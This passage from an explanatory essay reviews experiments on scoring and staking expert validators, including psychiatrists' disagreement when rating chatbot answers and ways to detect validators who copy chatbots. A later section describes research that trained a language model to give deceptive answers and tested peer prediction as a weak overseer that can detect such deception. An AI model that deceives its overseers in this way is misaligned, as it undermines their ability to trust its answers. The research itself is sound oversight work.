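- 423 people learned that the prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the actual outcomes.
- 428 people learned that the prizes would go to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The researchers explained both scoring methods in everyday language. Participants who predicted the superforecasters were more accurate than the lottery group and, on the main measure, almost exactly as accurate as those scored against outcomes. A second measure used each person's whole range of estimates instead of only the middle one. On that measure, the group scored against outcomes did significantly better, and the group that predicted the superforecasters improved on the lottery group by about two-thirds as much.

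This is good evidence that people will work towards a standard set by other people's judgements, but it is closer to a test of trusted checks than of agreement scoring. The 17 superforecasters competed for prizes based on the real outcomes and gained nothing by matching the participants, so the participants could not profit by coordinating on an easy answer. A niche field rarely has a panel with a proven record, and an operator who found one could use it to judge the corrections directly.

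Karger and colleagues also propose a version in which two teams predict each other, and they consider a case where one forecaster has read an obscure article in a foreign language. If each member of the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5 percent of the time, and members can share what they find. On a staked panel of five, at the same odds, the other four would all miss it 66 percent of the time. Sealed voting also works best when a member who has read the article doesn't tell the others.

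Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters tried this version, estimating how various policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams reached similar conclusions, but nobody can check most of them because the alternative policies never took effect. The exercise shows the method is practical, but the teams' agreement can't establish that their conclusions were right.

In *Two information aggregation mechanisms for predicting the opening weekend box office revenues*, Court, Gillen and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict how much films would earn on their opening weekend in Australia. Under one method, people earned more the closer they came to the group's median guess. Court and colleagues say that this "still performs well against data", and Lehmann agrees that it beat random guessing. The same people were much more accurate when their pay depended on actual revenues, but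 that method used a betting pool and asked different questions, which may have been easier. Lehmann adds that it isn't clear how much participants knew about the median rule. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that scoring people against each other makes them less accurate.

### When honesty takes work

The flat fee did well in the Halloween game partly because players already knew the answer. An expert validator has to do some work to find it. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) included this kind of effort in an experiment on peer betting, a rule under which people bet on how others will answer. As Lehmann describes it, participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had chosen. They could draw a marble from the chosen box as evidence, but only after completing an unpaid task.

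People who bet on the true answer did the most extra tasks, people who bet on their peers did fewer, and those on a flat fee did the fewest. The extra evidence also made their guesses more accurate. The experimenters explained the payments in full and never suggested that honesty paid best, so this is better evidence for the payment rule itself than most tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum. The results suggest that paying people according to their peers' answers can increase effort somewhat, though less than paying them according to the truth.

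But the marbles were the only new evidence available. If all participants could have asked a chatbot which box to pick, they might have skipped the task and bet on its answer. A very similar rule had no effect on honesty in a separate study, and Lehmann says more research is needed to explain why.

Radanovic and colleagues (2016) used a version of peer prediction in a setting closer to a panel's work, a real class whose students graded each other. Timko and colleagues (2023) used one to collect information from online workers about themselves. Both teams told participants the basic features of the rule and found small but significant improvements in the data. Peer prediction can evidently help in some practical settings, even though players exploited it in the Halloween experiment. But both schemes offered rewards, and a small average improvement may not justify slashing individual people's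 stakes.

### Money that people can lose

The Halloween players were guaranteed at least 10 cents a round, and Karger's forecasters kept their $5 whatever they predicted. In standard theory these guarantees hardly matter, because only the difference between the reward and the slash affects the incentive.

But people may dislike losing a dollar more than they enjoy gaining one. Suppose the conservator weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. With a $10 reward and a $40 slash, she needs an 89 percent chance of acceptance before she submits a correction, instead of 80 percent.

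A coordination experiment gives some idea of how people respond to losses, although it didn't test peer prediction. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) gave 680 Mechanical Turk workers a $10 bonus and deducted penalties from it over up to ten rounds. In the game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. If one goes to the canteen and the other to the office, both pay a penalty that can be hundreds of times larger than the penalty for meeting in the canteen.

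Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't rule out that her colleague will arrive at 9:00 and go to the office, so the office is the safe choice for her too. Someone who arrives at 8:40 then has to worry that her colleague will arrive at 8:50 and reason this way, and so on back to the earliest bus. The same kind of reasoning led Amanda and Ben to reject excellent corrections.

Most people didn't follow the chain very far. They kept trying to meet in the canteen, even after heavy penalties for choosing differently from their colleague. This is mildly reassuring about Amanda and Ben, because real panels probably won't reason their way into rejecting everything. It also suggests that people don't quickly learn from penalties how little they can rely on others to know. A conservator who has noticed the earlier repair might assume that the panel will notice it too, and she could lose several stakes before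 she learns otherwise. The $10 came from the experimenters, though, and people may be more careful with their own money.

Deposits also affect who takes part, because a staking scheme gets only people willing to put one down. This may keep out careless contributors, but it may also keep out people who are too poor to risk the money or who expect to disagree with the majority. An experiment that randomly assigns recruits to a payment rule can't measure this effect.

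### Knowledge worth eliciting

Most participants in these experiments weren't experts in what they were judging. A typical Halloween game took about five minutes, and Karger's participants usually spent about 40 minutes on ten questions. Lehmann notes at least six times in his review that participants did barely better than random guessing. In an experiment by Slamka and colleagues (2012), 78 people traded on prediction markets, some of which paid out based on market prices instead of real outcomes. The price-based markets did slightly worse than the ordinary one, but on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. An experiment with participants who know almost nothing about a subject can't show whether a rule would persuade knowledgeable people to share what they know.

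Professional participants are therefore especially interesting, but the psychologists and energy forecasters answered questions that the researchers couldn't check, at least at the time. An experimenter needs a right answer to measure accuracy, such as the sweet a player received or the price of oil on 30 June. So the results apply most directly to costly-to-check and known-later cases, where a right answer exists even if the operator doesn't have it yet.

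For contested cases, the closest evidence comes from philosophy. Schoenegger (2023) told some participants that truthful answers would score better under Prelec's rule, and their answers to four of seven philosophical questions differed significantly from those of people paid a fixed fee. A follow-up with different questions found no effect. The first result shows that the assurance changed people's answers, but nobody can tell whether the new answers were more accurate. The same would be true if a stake persuaded more conservators to vote for leaving the old wood alone.

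## Measurements of how far experts agree

How often a careful expert loses her stake depends on how often other careful experts agree with her. The calculations so far have assumed this rate, usually by using an error rate of 20 or 30 percent. Several research teams have measured agreement by asking experts to rate the same AI answers separately. Nobody in these studies earned or lost money by matching a colleague, so the raters had no reason to guess what the others would say.

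### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, studied advice on mental health. They invented 90 messages from people in mild or severe distress and had four language models answer each one. Three certified psychiatrists each rated all 360 answers without knowing which model had written them, producing 1,080 annotations. Each annotation scored an answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and how clearly the answer explained a chatbot's limits. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scoring rubric, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

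Inter-rater reliability is how closely raters agree when they score the same answers. One measure of it, the intraclass correlation (ICC), is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. If the ICC is 0.25, a quarter of the variation comes from the answers, and the rest comes from differences between raters and random noise. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

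Krippendorff's alpha compares two kinds of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (disagreement on the same answer) / (disagreement between scores drawn at random).

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
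| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

A single psychiatrist's rating was therefore unreliable on every factor. By the standard formula, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would require averaging the ratings of nine such psychiatrists across all factors together, and 32 on boundaries.

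The negative alpha for boundaries means that the psychiatrists disagreed more about the same answer than randomly drawn scores would. Jafari and colleagues describe this as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but a fixed difference in strictness is enough to produce it. If two raters always gave a 4 and the third always gave a 2, alpha would be about −0.5. The actual scores were not far from that pattern. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 92 percent of all answers and to 96 percent of those that psychiatrist A scored 4. Their averages on this factor were 1.69 points apart.

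A low reliability statistic can also mislead when nearly all the items deserve the same score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items. Both pass almost everything, so they would have agreed on 82 items by chance. Cohen's kappa, another common statistic, counts only the agreement beyond chance, which here gives (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97 percent of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, yet kappa was only 0.14. This effect doesn't explain the psychiatrists' low figures, because any two of them gave the same score only 32 to 38 percent of the time.

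The three raters disagreed somewhat more where mistakes are most dangerous. Their scores lay 0.60 points from their average for answers that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 points for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed category, and seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned suicide or self-harm. However, the raters disagreed marginally more about answers that might reinforce hallucinations than about either.

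### Three outlooks behind the scores

Each psychiatrist gave an interview after finishing the ratings. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C looked for cultural context and said that nobody could know how isolated a user was or what help they could reach. C therefore gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

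Jafari and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging or discussing them will not reveal a correct answer.

People can invent good reasons for their scores afterwards, but C's explanation fits the long run of 2s very well. The study had only one psychiatrist per outlook, so it can't separate the effect of the outlook from that of the person. C also wasn't strict about everything, and gave the highest scores on both harm factors. Jafari and colleagues take these scores to mean that C saw the most danger, but their rubric defines a 5 as no foreseeable harm. If C followed the rubric, C found the answers less harmful than the others did.

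### The same expert loses every time

If experts disagree at random, slashing spreads the losses among them, and steady rewards can cover them. But an expert whose outlook consistently differs from the others' will keep bearing the losses.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three raters grade 30 corrections. A rater earns $10 for each score within one point of the panel's median and loses $10 of her stake for any score further away. Two raters always give the same score, and the third always scores 1.5 points lower. The median is always the first two raters' score, so the third loses $10 on every correction. Now suppose that all three judge corrections the same way, but on each correction one of them, chosen at random, scores 1.5 points too low.

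| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady difference: penalties | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Steady difference: earnings | $300 | $300 | −$300 |
| Random error: average penalties | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Random error: average earnings | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The operator collects 30 penalties in both cases, and Krippendorff's alpha is identical because each correction receives the same set of scores. The operator can see the difference only by looking at each rater's record. The example is fairly robust to noise in the scores. If every score independently moves up half a point, down half a point or not at all, with equal odds, the third rater loses stake on about 52 percent of corrections and the other two still never do.

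The third rater has good reason to leave and will do so, and the remaining two agree perfectly. An operator watching only the agreement rate would see a large improvement, although nobody's judgement had changed.

Real panels can contain a minority that regularly disagrees with the majority. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators judged whether simplified legal text kept its legal meaning. Their agreement (alpha) was only 0.10 because two of them regularly disagreed with the other three. If all five had staked money on the majority's verdict, those two would have regularly lost money to the other three.

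An operator could compare each rating with that rater's usual level, which would remove the penalty in the illustration. The quotas in Zhang and colleagues' enforced agreement do something similar for pass-or-fail votes. But the adjustment works only if the raters rank the corrections in roughly the same order. It would have done little for psychiatrist C on boundaries, who gave nearly every answer a 2 and so hardly ranked them.

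### Where a verdict carries information

In other fields, agreement among experts varies widely, and the type of question explains much of the variation. In *MKA* (2026), raters checked work from 50 professional tasks against narrow pass-or-fail criteria. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked people from 44 occupations which of two pieces of work in their own field was better, and each comparison took over an hour on average. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), annotators trained in French civil law decided whether a court had applied an article of law without citing it.

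These agreement rates give a rough idea of how a staked panel would perform. The last column below gives the chance that at least four of five raters would accept a good correction, assuming that a right answer exists, that errors are independent, and that raters are equally accurate on good and bad work.

| Question | Raw agreement between two experts | Chance that the panel accepts a good correction |
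|---|---|---|
| Does the work meet a narrow criterion? | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| Is the clinical answer correct? | 80–89% | 90–97% |
| Which piece of work is better? | 71% | 78% |
| Did the court apply this article? | 67% | 71% |

With a $10 reward and a $40 slash, a contributor needs an 80 percent chance of acceptance to break even. Under these generous assumptions, correcting a clinical fact would be worth the risk, but correcting the last two kinds of judgement would lose her money on average, even when she was certain she was right. The *GDPval* figure is approximate because Patwardhan and colleagues allowed ties and counted half an agreement when one expert called a tie and another had a preference.

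Experts can also agree on some complex medical judgements. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the average of five experts' ratings had an ICC of 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the factor. That corresponds to about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert, well above the psychiatrists' 0.09 to 0.30. The experts agreed most about diagnoses and least about how patients should take the medicine.

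The German physicians agreed reasonably well on correctness, with an average kappa of 0.61. They agreed little on how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21. That is a problem for any operator who wants to pay more for difficult corrections, because the panel may be able to recognise a right answer without agreeing on how much to pay for it.

### Errors that expert review missed

The rate of agreement limits how accurate a panel can be. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. The French annotators agreed on 67 percent of cases, so if each case had a right answer, their average accuracy was at most 83 percent. Agreement doesn't guarantee any accuracy, because two people who always agree could be wrong every time.

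Expert-written problems can contain errors even in mathematics, where each question has a provable answer. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems for testing AI models published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced in June that, after human review, the new version addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 of the original 350 and removing 12.

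The update changed or removed 43 percent of the 300 easier problems and 38 percent of the 50 hardest. Epoch AI doesn't say how many of these had a wrong final answer rather than some other fault, so the experts may have approved a wrong answer less often than the overall figure of 42 percent suggests. Even so, specialists had reviewed the problems and missed many faults. Checking is slow, because a typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve and the hardest take days. A reviewer would often be tempted to check only that the solution looked plausible.

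A stake might have made the reviewers more careful if someone had later scored them against the corrected answers. Scoring them by how far they agreed with each other could instead have penalised any reviewer who reported an error the others had missed.

### Keeping the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues propose that developers keep consulting experts, but measure reliability separately for each factor and average the scores only where it is adequate. For the other factors, each expert would declare a clinical outlook before starting, and the data would record that outlook with every rating. Developers could then treat wide disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. For a crisis line, they could give more weight to psychiatrists whose approach suits people in immediate danger. Such weighting is harder for a general chatbot, because its developer doesn't know whether the next user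 will be in crisis or just curious.

The operator of a staking scheme could compare validators only with others who had declared the same outlook. A conservator who would leave the old wood alone would then be compared with colleagues who share that principle.

Jafari and colleagues haven't tested their proposal. With money at stake, a validator could declare whichever outlook had the most predictable members. Small fields are a more basic obstacle. If three psychiatrists have three different outlooks, none has a colleague who shares their outlook to be compared with. A dozen conservators divided evenly among three schools would leave four in each, too few for a panel of five.

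### Clearer rubrics and more training

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement on a closely related task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom showed some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 specific items. The clinicians had trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.77, above the usual minimum, and all three raters agreed on 75 percent of the judgements.

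This is strong evidence that the level of disagreement about suicide in psychiatry is not fixed. But the remaining disagreements were often serious. In the most common kind, 27.5 percent of the total, one clinician saw best practice and another saw high potential for harm. All six clinicians worked for the same company, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that its shared culture and procedures may have raised their agreement.

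Dissent was also unevenly distributed. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. In the 113 cases where two raters outvoted the third, the psychologist was the dissenter only 7 times. If raters had lost a stake each time they dissented, the counsellors and therapists would have lost one on about 12 percent of their judgements and the psychologists on under 2 percent. The psychologists may have applied the rubric more accurately, in which case the penalties would have worked as intended, or the two professions may see some conversations differently. The agreement figures are consistent with either explanation.

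The rubric also settled the question that had divided psychiatrists A and C. Under it, a chatbot is "suboptimal" if it doesn't explicitly say that it is an AI. A clinician who thinks a referral is enough can apply that rule without agreeing with it. By contrast, in the rubric that Jafari and colleagues used, a 4 for boundaries required a clear statement of the chatbot's role, while a 2 described an answer that had no disclaimer and also strayed into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that stayed within its role, referred the user to a doctor and never mentioned being an AI fitted neither description. This wording may therefore explain some of the 1.69-point gap, although Jafari and colleagues thought better measurement couldn't resolve it. Separate questions about the disclaimer and the referral would probably have led the psychiatrists to agree much more about what each answer contained,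 though they could still have disagreed about whether it needed a disclaimer.

In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts scored answers one point of information at a time instead of as a whole. Their agreement on correctness improved by 11 percent, but their agreement on relevance stayed low. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations about resolving conflicts and managing projects. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was still only 0.45 to 0.64 after several rounds of calibration.

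### Better judgement or closer conformity

A good rubric can improve a rater's judgement by listing checks she would have overlooked. It can also produce agreement by specifying which side of a dispute raters should take. The rubric's author, who in Sapien's case is the buyer, then decides the contested question before any validator sees the correction. That may be reasonable, since a museum may legitimately want instruments that visitors can hear. But slashing would then enforce the museum's policy, and a validator's losses would be little evidence of her skill as a conservator.

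Jafari and colleagues kept their calibration short partly because they feared that longer discussion would produce group conformity. Very little shared guidance may be enough to raise agreement. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), language models graded texts first by their own criteria and then with a shared list of criterion names. The list included no advice on how to apply the criteria, yet the correlation between the models' scores more than doubled. Some of that increase is legitimate, because graders' scores can be compared only if they measure the same thing, but none of it can have come from new knowledge about the texts.

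If some answers are checkable, an operator can test whether training validators on a rubric makes them more accurate or only makes them agree more. She could give them a set of corrections that a laboratory has already tested, and have them judge half before the training and half after. If only agreement rises, the training has taught the validators to judge alike, and slashing them for disagreement will reinforce that conformity.

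## Tests in which models take part in the judging

Experts who learned from the same textbook can share its mistakes, and a panel that relies on the model it is meant to correct can share that model's mistakes. The scheme may then slash a contributor for pointing out exactly the kind of error the developer hoped to find. A verdict can come to depend on the model in four ways:

- The model scores the correction itself, for example by how probable it finds the text.
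- A related model acts as gatekeeper and accepts or rejects corrections.
- Human validators ask a chatbot about the correction and vote as it advises.
- The operator trains the model on the correction and counts it as good if the model then does better on a test set, but the same process labelled the test set.

### Scoring a correction by its likelihood

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, so an operator can use it to calculate the probability of a text that someone else wrote. The score is usually the natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

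Suppose the model gives "epoxy" a probability of 0.9 as the way to close the crack and "animal glue" a probability of 0.05. Someone who repeats the model's mistake scores ln 0.9, or −0.11. The conservator who corrects it scores ln 0.05, or −3.0. Any cut-off that slashes the first person's stake also slashes the conservator's. The gap widens as the model assigns its error a higher probability. At probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005, the scores are −0.01 and −5.3.

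Reversing the score, so that the operator pays for corrections to which the model assigns low probability, doesn't help. Someone who pasted in unrelated text would earn more than the conservator, because likelihood separates familiar answers from unfamiliar ones, and in a niche field both the best and the worst corrections are unfamiliar.

A score of this kind also favours the model's own answers, because a model mostly writes text to which it assigns a high probability. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, measured how useful such scores are for mathematics. Three small models each wrote several solutions to a problem, and each model then picked the solution to which it assigned the highest probability. This raised accuracy, and in most cases the gain was largest when a different model picked the solution. Lu and colleagues (2025),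 whose work they cite, found that checking adds less when the writer and the checker are similar. An operator who wants a model to judge a correction should therefore at least use one from a different family, although models from different families may have been trained on the same outdated textbook.

### Validators who copy a chatbot

Human validators can secretly use a model to do their judging. In a 2023 experiment, as many as 40 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to write summaries they were supposed to write themselves. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure and proposes a way to stop paying people for copying.

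Their method adds one step to correlated agreement, which pays validators when their judgments of the same correction match and charges them when their judgments of different corrections match. The operator first has a chatbot judge every correction and groups the corrections by its verdict. She then scores validators only within each group, so that the corrections used to calculate the bonus and the deduction have the same chatbot verdict.

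A validator who copies that chatbot always says "sound" in one group and "unsound" in the other. If her colleague copies it too, their verdicts match on every correction, but they also match when compared across different corrections in the same group, so each validator scores 1 − 1 = 0. Under the original rule, copying a shared source scored 0.42, while honest work scored 0.115.

Validators who copy a chatbot score exactly zero only if the operator has sampled the same answers. Suppose two validators copy a different chatbot from the operator's, and the two chatbots agree on 90 percent of corrections and each rate 70 percent as sound. The validators score about 0.18, which is more than honest validators score. How well the method works therefore depends on how closely the operator's sample resembles the answers being copied.

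Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of human judgements. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, two ordinary labellers and two experts compared pairs of chatbot answers, making 10,461 comparisons in total. The researchers also had five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answer the same questions.

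Their strongest guarantee requires that, once the operator has sorted by her own chatbot sample, another chatbot sample carries almost no further information about the truth or about other copiers' answers. This condition usually failed, even when both samples came from the same model. A weaker condition requires that, after sorting, human judgements have more in common with each other than copied answers have with human judgements or with one another. It generally held, but only when the operator sampled the model that the copiers used. When it holds, honest work pays better than copying some or all answers. This guarantee doesn't cover a validator who does the work and then blends her own judgement with the chatbot's, for example by answering "sound" whenever either judgement is "sound".

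In one comparison, GPT-4's labels were more informative about a human's labels than one expert's labels were about another's. An expert would have earned more by copying GPT-4 than by giving her own opinion, but sorting by a separate GPT-4 sample reversed this.

### Catching copiers and slashing them

The researchers then replaced some of the real labellers with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random and up to a fifth mostly gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

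| What people judged | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the comment hateful? | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Is it offensive? | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Is it toxic? | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Which answer is better? | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Sorting made little difference for the comments but a large one for the comparison of answers, which is the task most like judging a correction. It also made bad failures rarer on that task. In the worst tenth of trials, correlated agreement fell to 0.43 or below, so cheats tended to outscore honest people, while the corresponding figure for the new method was 0.77. The operator doesn't have to put every question to the chatbot, since sampling half of them was nearly always enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

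These are good results for cleaning a dataset, but 0.85 is too low for slashing. Suppose that 15 percent of validators copy, that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the operator sets the cut-off to catch exactly 80 percent of the copiers. She would also slash about 27 percent of the honest validators, and nearly two-thirds of those slashed would be honest. Even at 0.94, more than a third would be. Some of the original labellers may have been cheating, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the scores could separate cheaters from honest labellers better than these figures suggest.

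The operator also has to guess which chatbot people use. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each validator against several candidate chatbots and keeping the lowest score. This catches more copiers, but it also gives an honest validator more chances to resemble one of them.

### Experts who rightly agree with the model

A validator who reads every correction and reaches the same verdicts as the chatbot scores zero, just like one who copied it. The rule pays for information that the chatbot didn't already provide, and there is less of that as chatbots improve. In the running example, 80 percent of corrections are sound and validators judge 80 percent correctly. If the chatbot's errors are independent of theirs and it is equally accurate on sound and unsound corrections, honest work earns the following:

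| Chatbot used for sorting | Average score for honest work | Pay per point needed to cover $5 of care |
|---|---|---|
| Its verdicts are unrelated to quality | 0.115 | $43 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.085 | $59 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.031 | $162 |
| Always right | 0 | No amount is enough |

With the chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time, a validator who rightly agrees that a correction is sound earns an average of only 0.04 points, while one who rightly rejects a correction that the chatbot accepted earns 0.56. An operator who already has the chatbot's judgment may accept this difference, because confirmation is less useful to her than a well-founded objection. But confirmation takes just as much work. If she slashes validators with low scores, she will take stake from experts in the topics where the chatbot is most accurate.

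The conservator with an unusual but correct opinion does a little better than before. Suppose again that only 30 percent of validators would recognise a sound correction, and that the chatbot rejects it. She still earns more by voting "unsound" against her own judgment, but the difference is now 0.40 points instead of 0.76. The difference is smaller because the chatbot has already filtered out many of the easy cases, so "sound" is a less common vote among the corrections it rejects.

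The method can also fail in the opposite way, when the model is more accurate than the people. If two conservators learned an outdated rule that the chatbot doesn't follow, their shared mistakes count as information missing from the chatbot's output, so the method pays for them. Zhang and colleagues accept this and limit their method to tasks where human judgement is still the standard. That limit excludes more tasks now than when they ran their tests, because the chatbots a validator can use today are far stronger than all five models they tested.

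### Scoring an answer by how well it predicts another

Correlated agreement can score a vote but not a written correction. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use language models to extend peer prediction to free text. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate model, usually a small one, then estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer it read gets a score equal to the increase in the log of that probability.

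Suppose the small model gives Ben's answer a probability of 0.05 before it reads Amanda's and 0.20 afterwards. Amanda scores ln 0.20 − ln 0.05, or 1.39. If her answer were misleading and lowered the probability to 0.02, she would score −0.92. The participants take turns in both roles, and the final score is the average over all the pairs. Real answers were 300 to 1,000 words long, so the actual probabilities were tiny, but the calculation is the same.

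In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a question from the 1982 SAT. How many times does a circle turn as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius? Most people say three, which was also the official answer. The right answer is four, because going around the circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can usually predict that others will say three, but they can't predict that she will say four. Her better predictions identify her as the expert even though she is outnumbered.

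The test could equally favour a crank who believes the answer is seven and knows that everyone else will say three. The proof excludes cranks by assuming that all participants start from the same beliefs and interpret evidence correctly. Under that assumption, honest answers are an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more. A second theorem drops the assumption of identical starting beliefs, but it needs many participants and many predicting models, and their beliefs must be representative of a common population. The theory also assumes that each participant has only one private answer to report or distort, so it doesn't cover someone who could copy a shared chatbot instead.

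In the main training experiment, the researchers first taught a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high and one low peer-prediction score. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. Training worked less well when it used the verdicts of a model with 7 billion parameters that simply judged which answers were good.

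The researchers also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Direct judgement did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction worked well even when the size gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak predictor relies heavily on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction and to the deceiver's score. The pattern did not hold throughout. In a separate set of pairings, a predictor with 7 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 81 percent of questions when it rated a smaller model, but one with 3 billion did so on only 44 percent when it rated a larger model.

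### Honest answers and correct answers

Telling honest answers from deceptive ones isn't the same as telling correct answers from mistaken ones, which matters more for expert corrections. Qiu and colleagues also calculated how strongly each kind of score was correlated with correctness on individual questions:

| Size of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
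| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest predictor, peer prediction gave correct answers slightly lower scores than wrong ones. Direct judgement by the largest model had the best figure in the table. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, and that averages over whole subjects look much better. The correlation was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but only 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Instrument conservation involves some chemistry, but much of it is closer to the subjects where the method did badly.

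The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. A predictor with 7 billion parameters favoured the honest participants when one in four was deceptive, but favoured the deceivers when two or three were. A much smaller predictor still tended to favour honesty with two deceivers, and gave mixed results with three. When a field has learned the wrong rule, its experts are honest, but their answers give the predictor much the same input as those of a deceptive majority, because most of them support the same false conclusion.

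In the slides, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge the problem of the lone expert. If Amanda knows that only she has a piece of information, reporting it can't help anyone predict Ben, so she has no incentive to mention it. They suggest making the group so large and varied that she can never be sure she is alone, and they offer the same remedy for collusion. They call both remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions". In a field with a dozen specialists, though, the conservator may know that nobody else has examined the old repair.

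### Taking the last answer as the reference

Feng and colleagues use almost the same score to train models without any labels. Three models answer a question in turn, each after reading the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference, and each earlier model is scored by how much its answer raises the probability that the model assigns to the last answer. This resembles Srinivasan and colleagues' prediction market, in which the last forecast is used in place of the truth.

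After five rounds of training on each of three sets of mathematics problems, the accuracy of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the set. Feng and colleagues chose mathematics because they could check the answers afterwards. Their results show that a group of models can sometimes improve without outside help.

It is less clear why the method works. A model whose answer does little to predict the last model's answer gets a larger update, which is meant to push it towards the group's conclusion. But under the published formula, every model except the last trains on its own answer. The training weight rises from 0.27 at a score of 3 to 0.73 at a score of −3, so the formula, taken literally, trains a model hardest on the answers that the group moved away from. Only the last model trains on the group's answer, and the order changes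 each round, so much of the improvement may come from the last model's training.

Whatever the cause, the reference is only as good as the last model. If the first two models recommend epoxy, the third will probably do the same, because it has read their answers. Training would then make all three more confident in the error, and the scores would not reveal it.

### A model as gatekeeper

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) combine a model judge with staking. They propose a market in which people bet on a question, such as which AI model is best at some task, and submit evidence, in this case test questions with answers. Once enough evidence has arrived, the market draws a winning model at random, with better odds for models that answered more questions correctly. Questions with false answers would distort these odds, so somebody has to keep them out.

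They argue that peer prediction won't work here because the people checking the evidence may also be betting. A checker who has already bet wants to approve only the evidence that supports that bet. One who plans to bet later wants to reject everything, because each accepted item reduces what later traders can earn. A small field of experts has a similar problem because the same dozen people may submit corrections, judge them and compete for the rewards.

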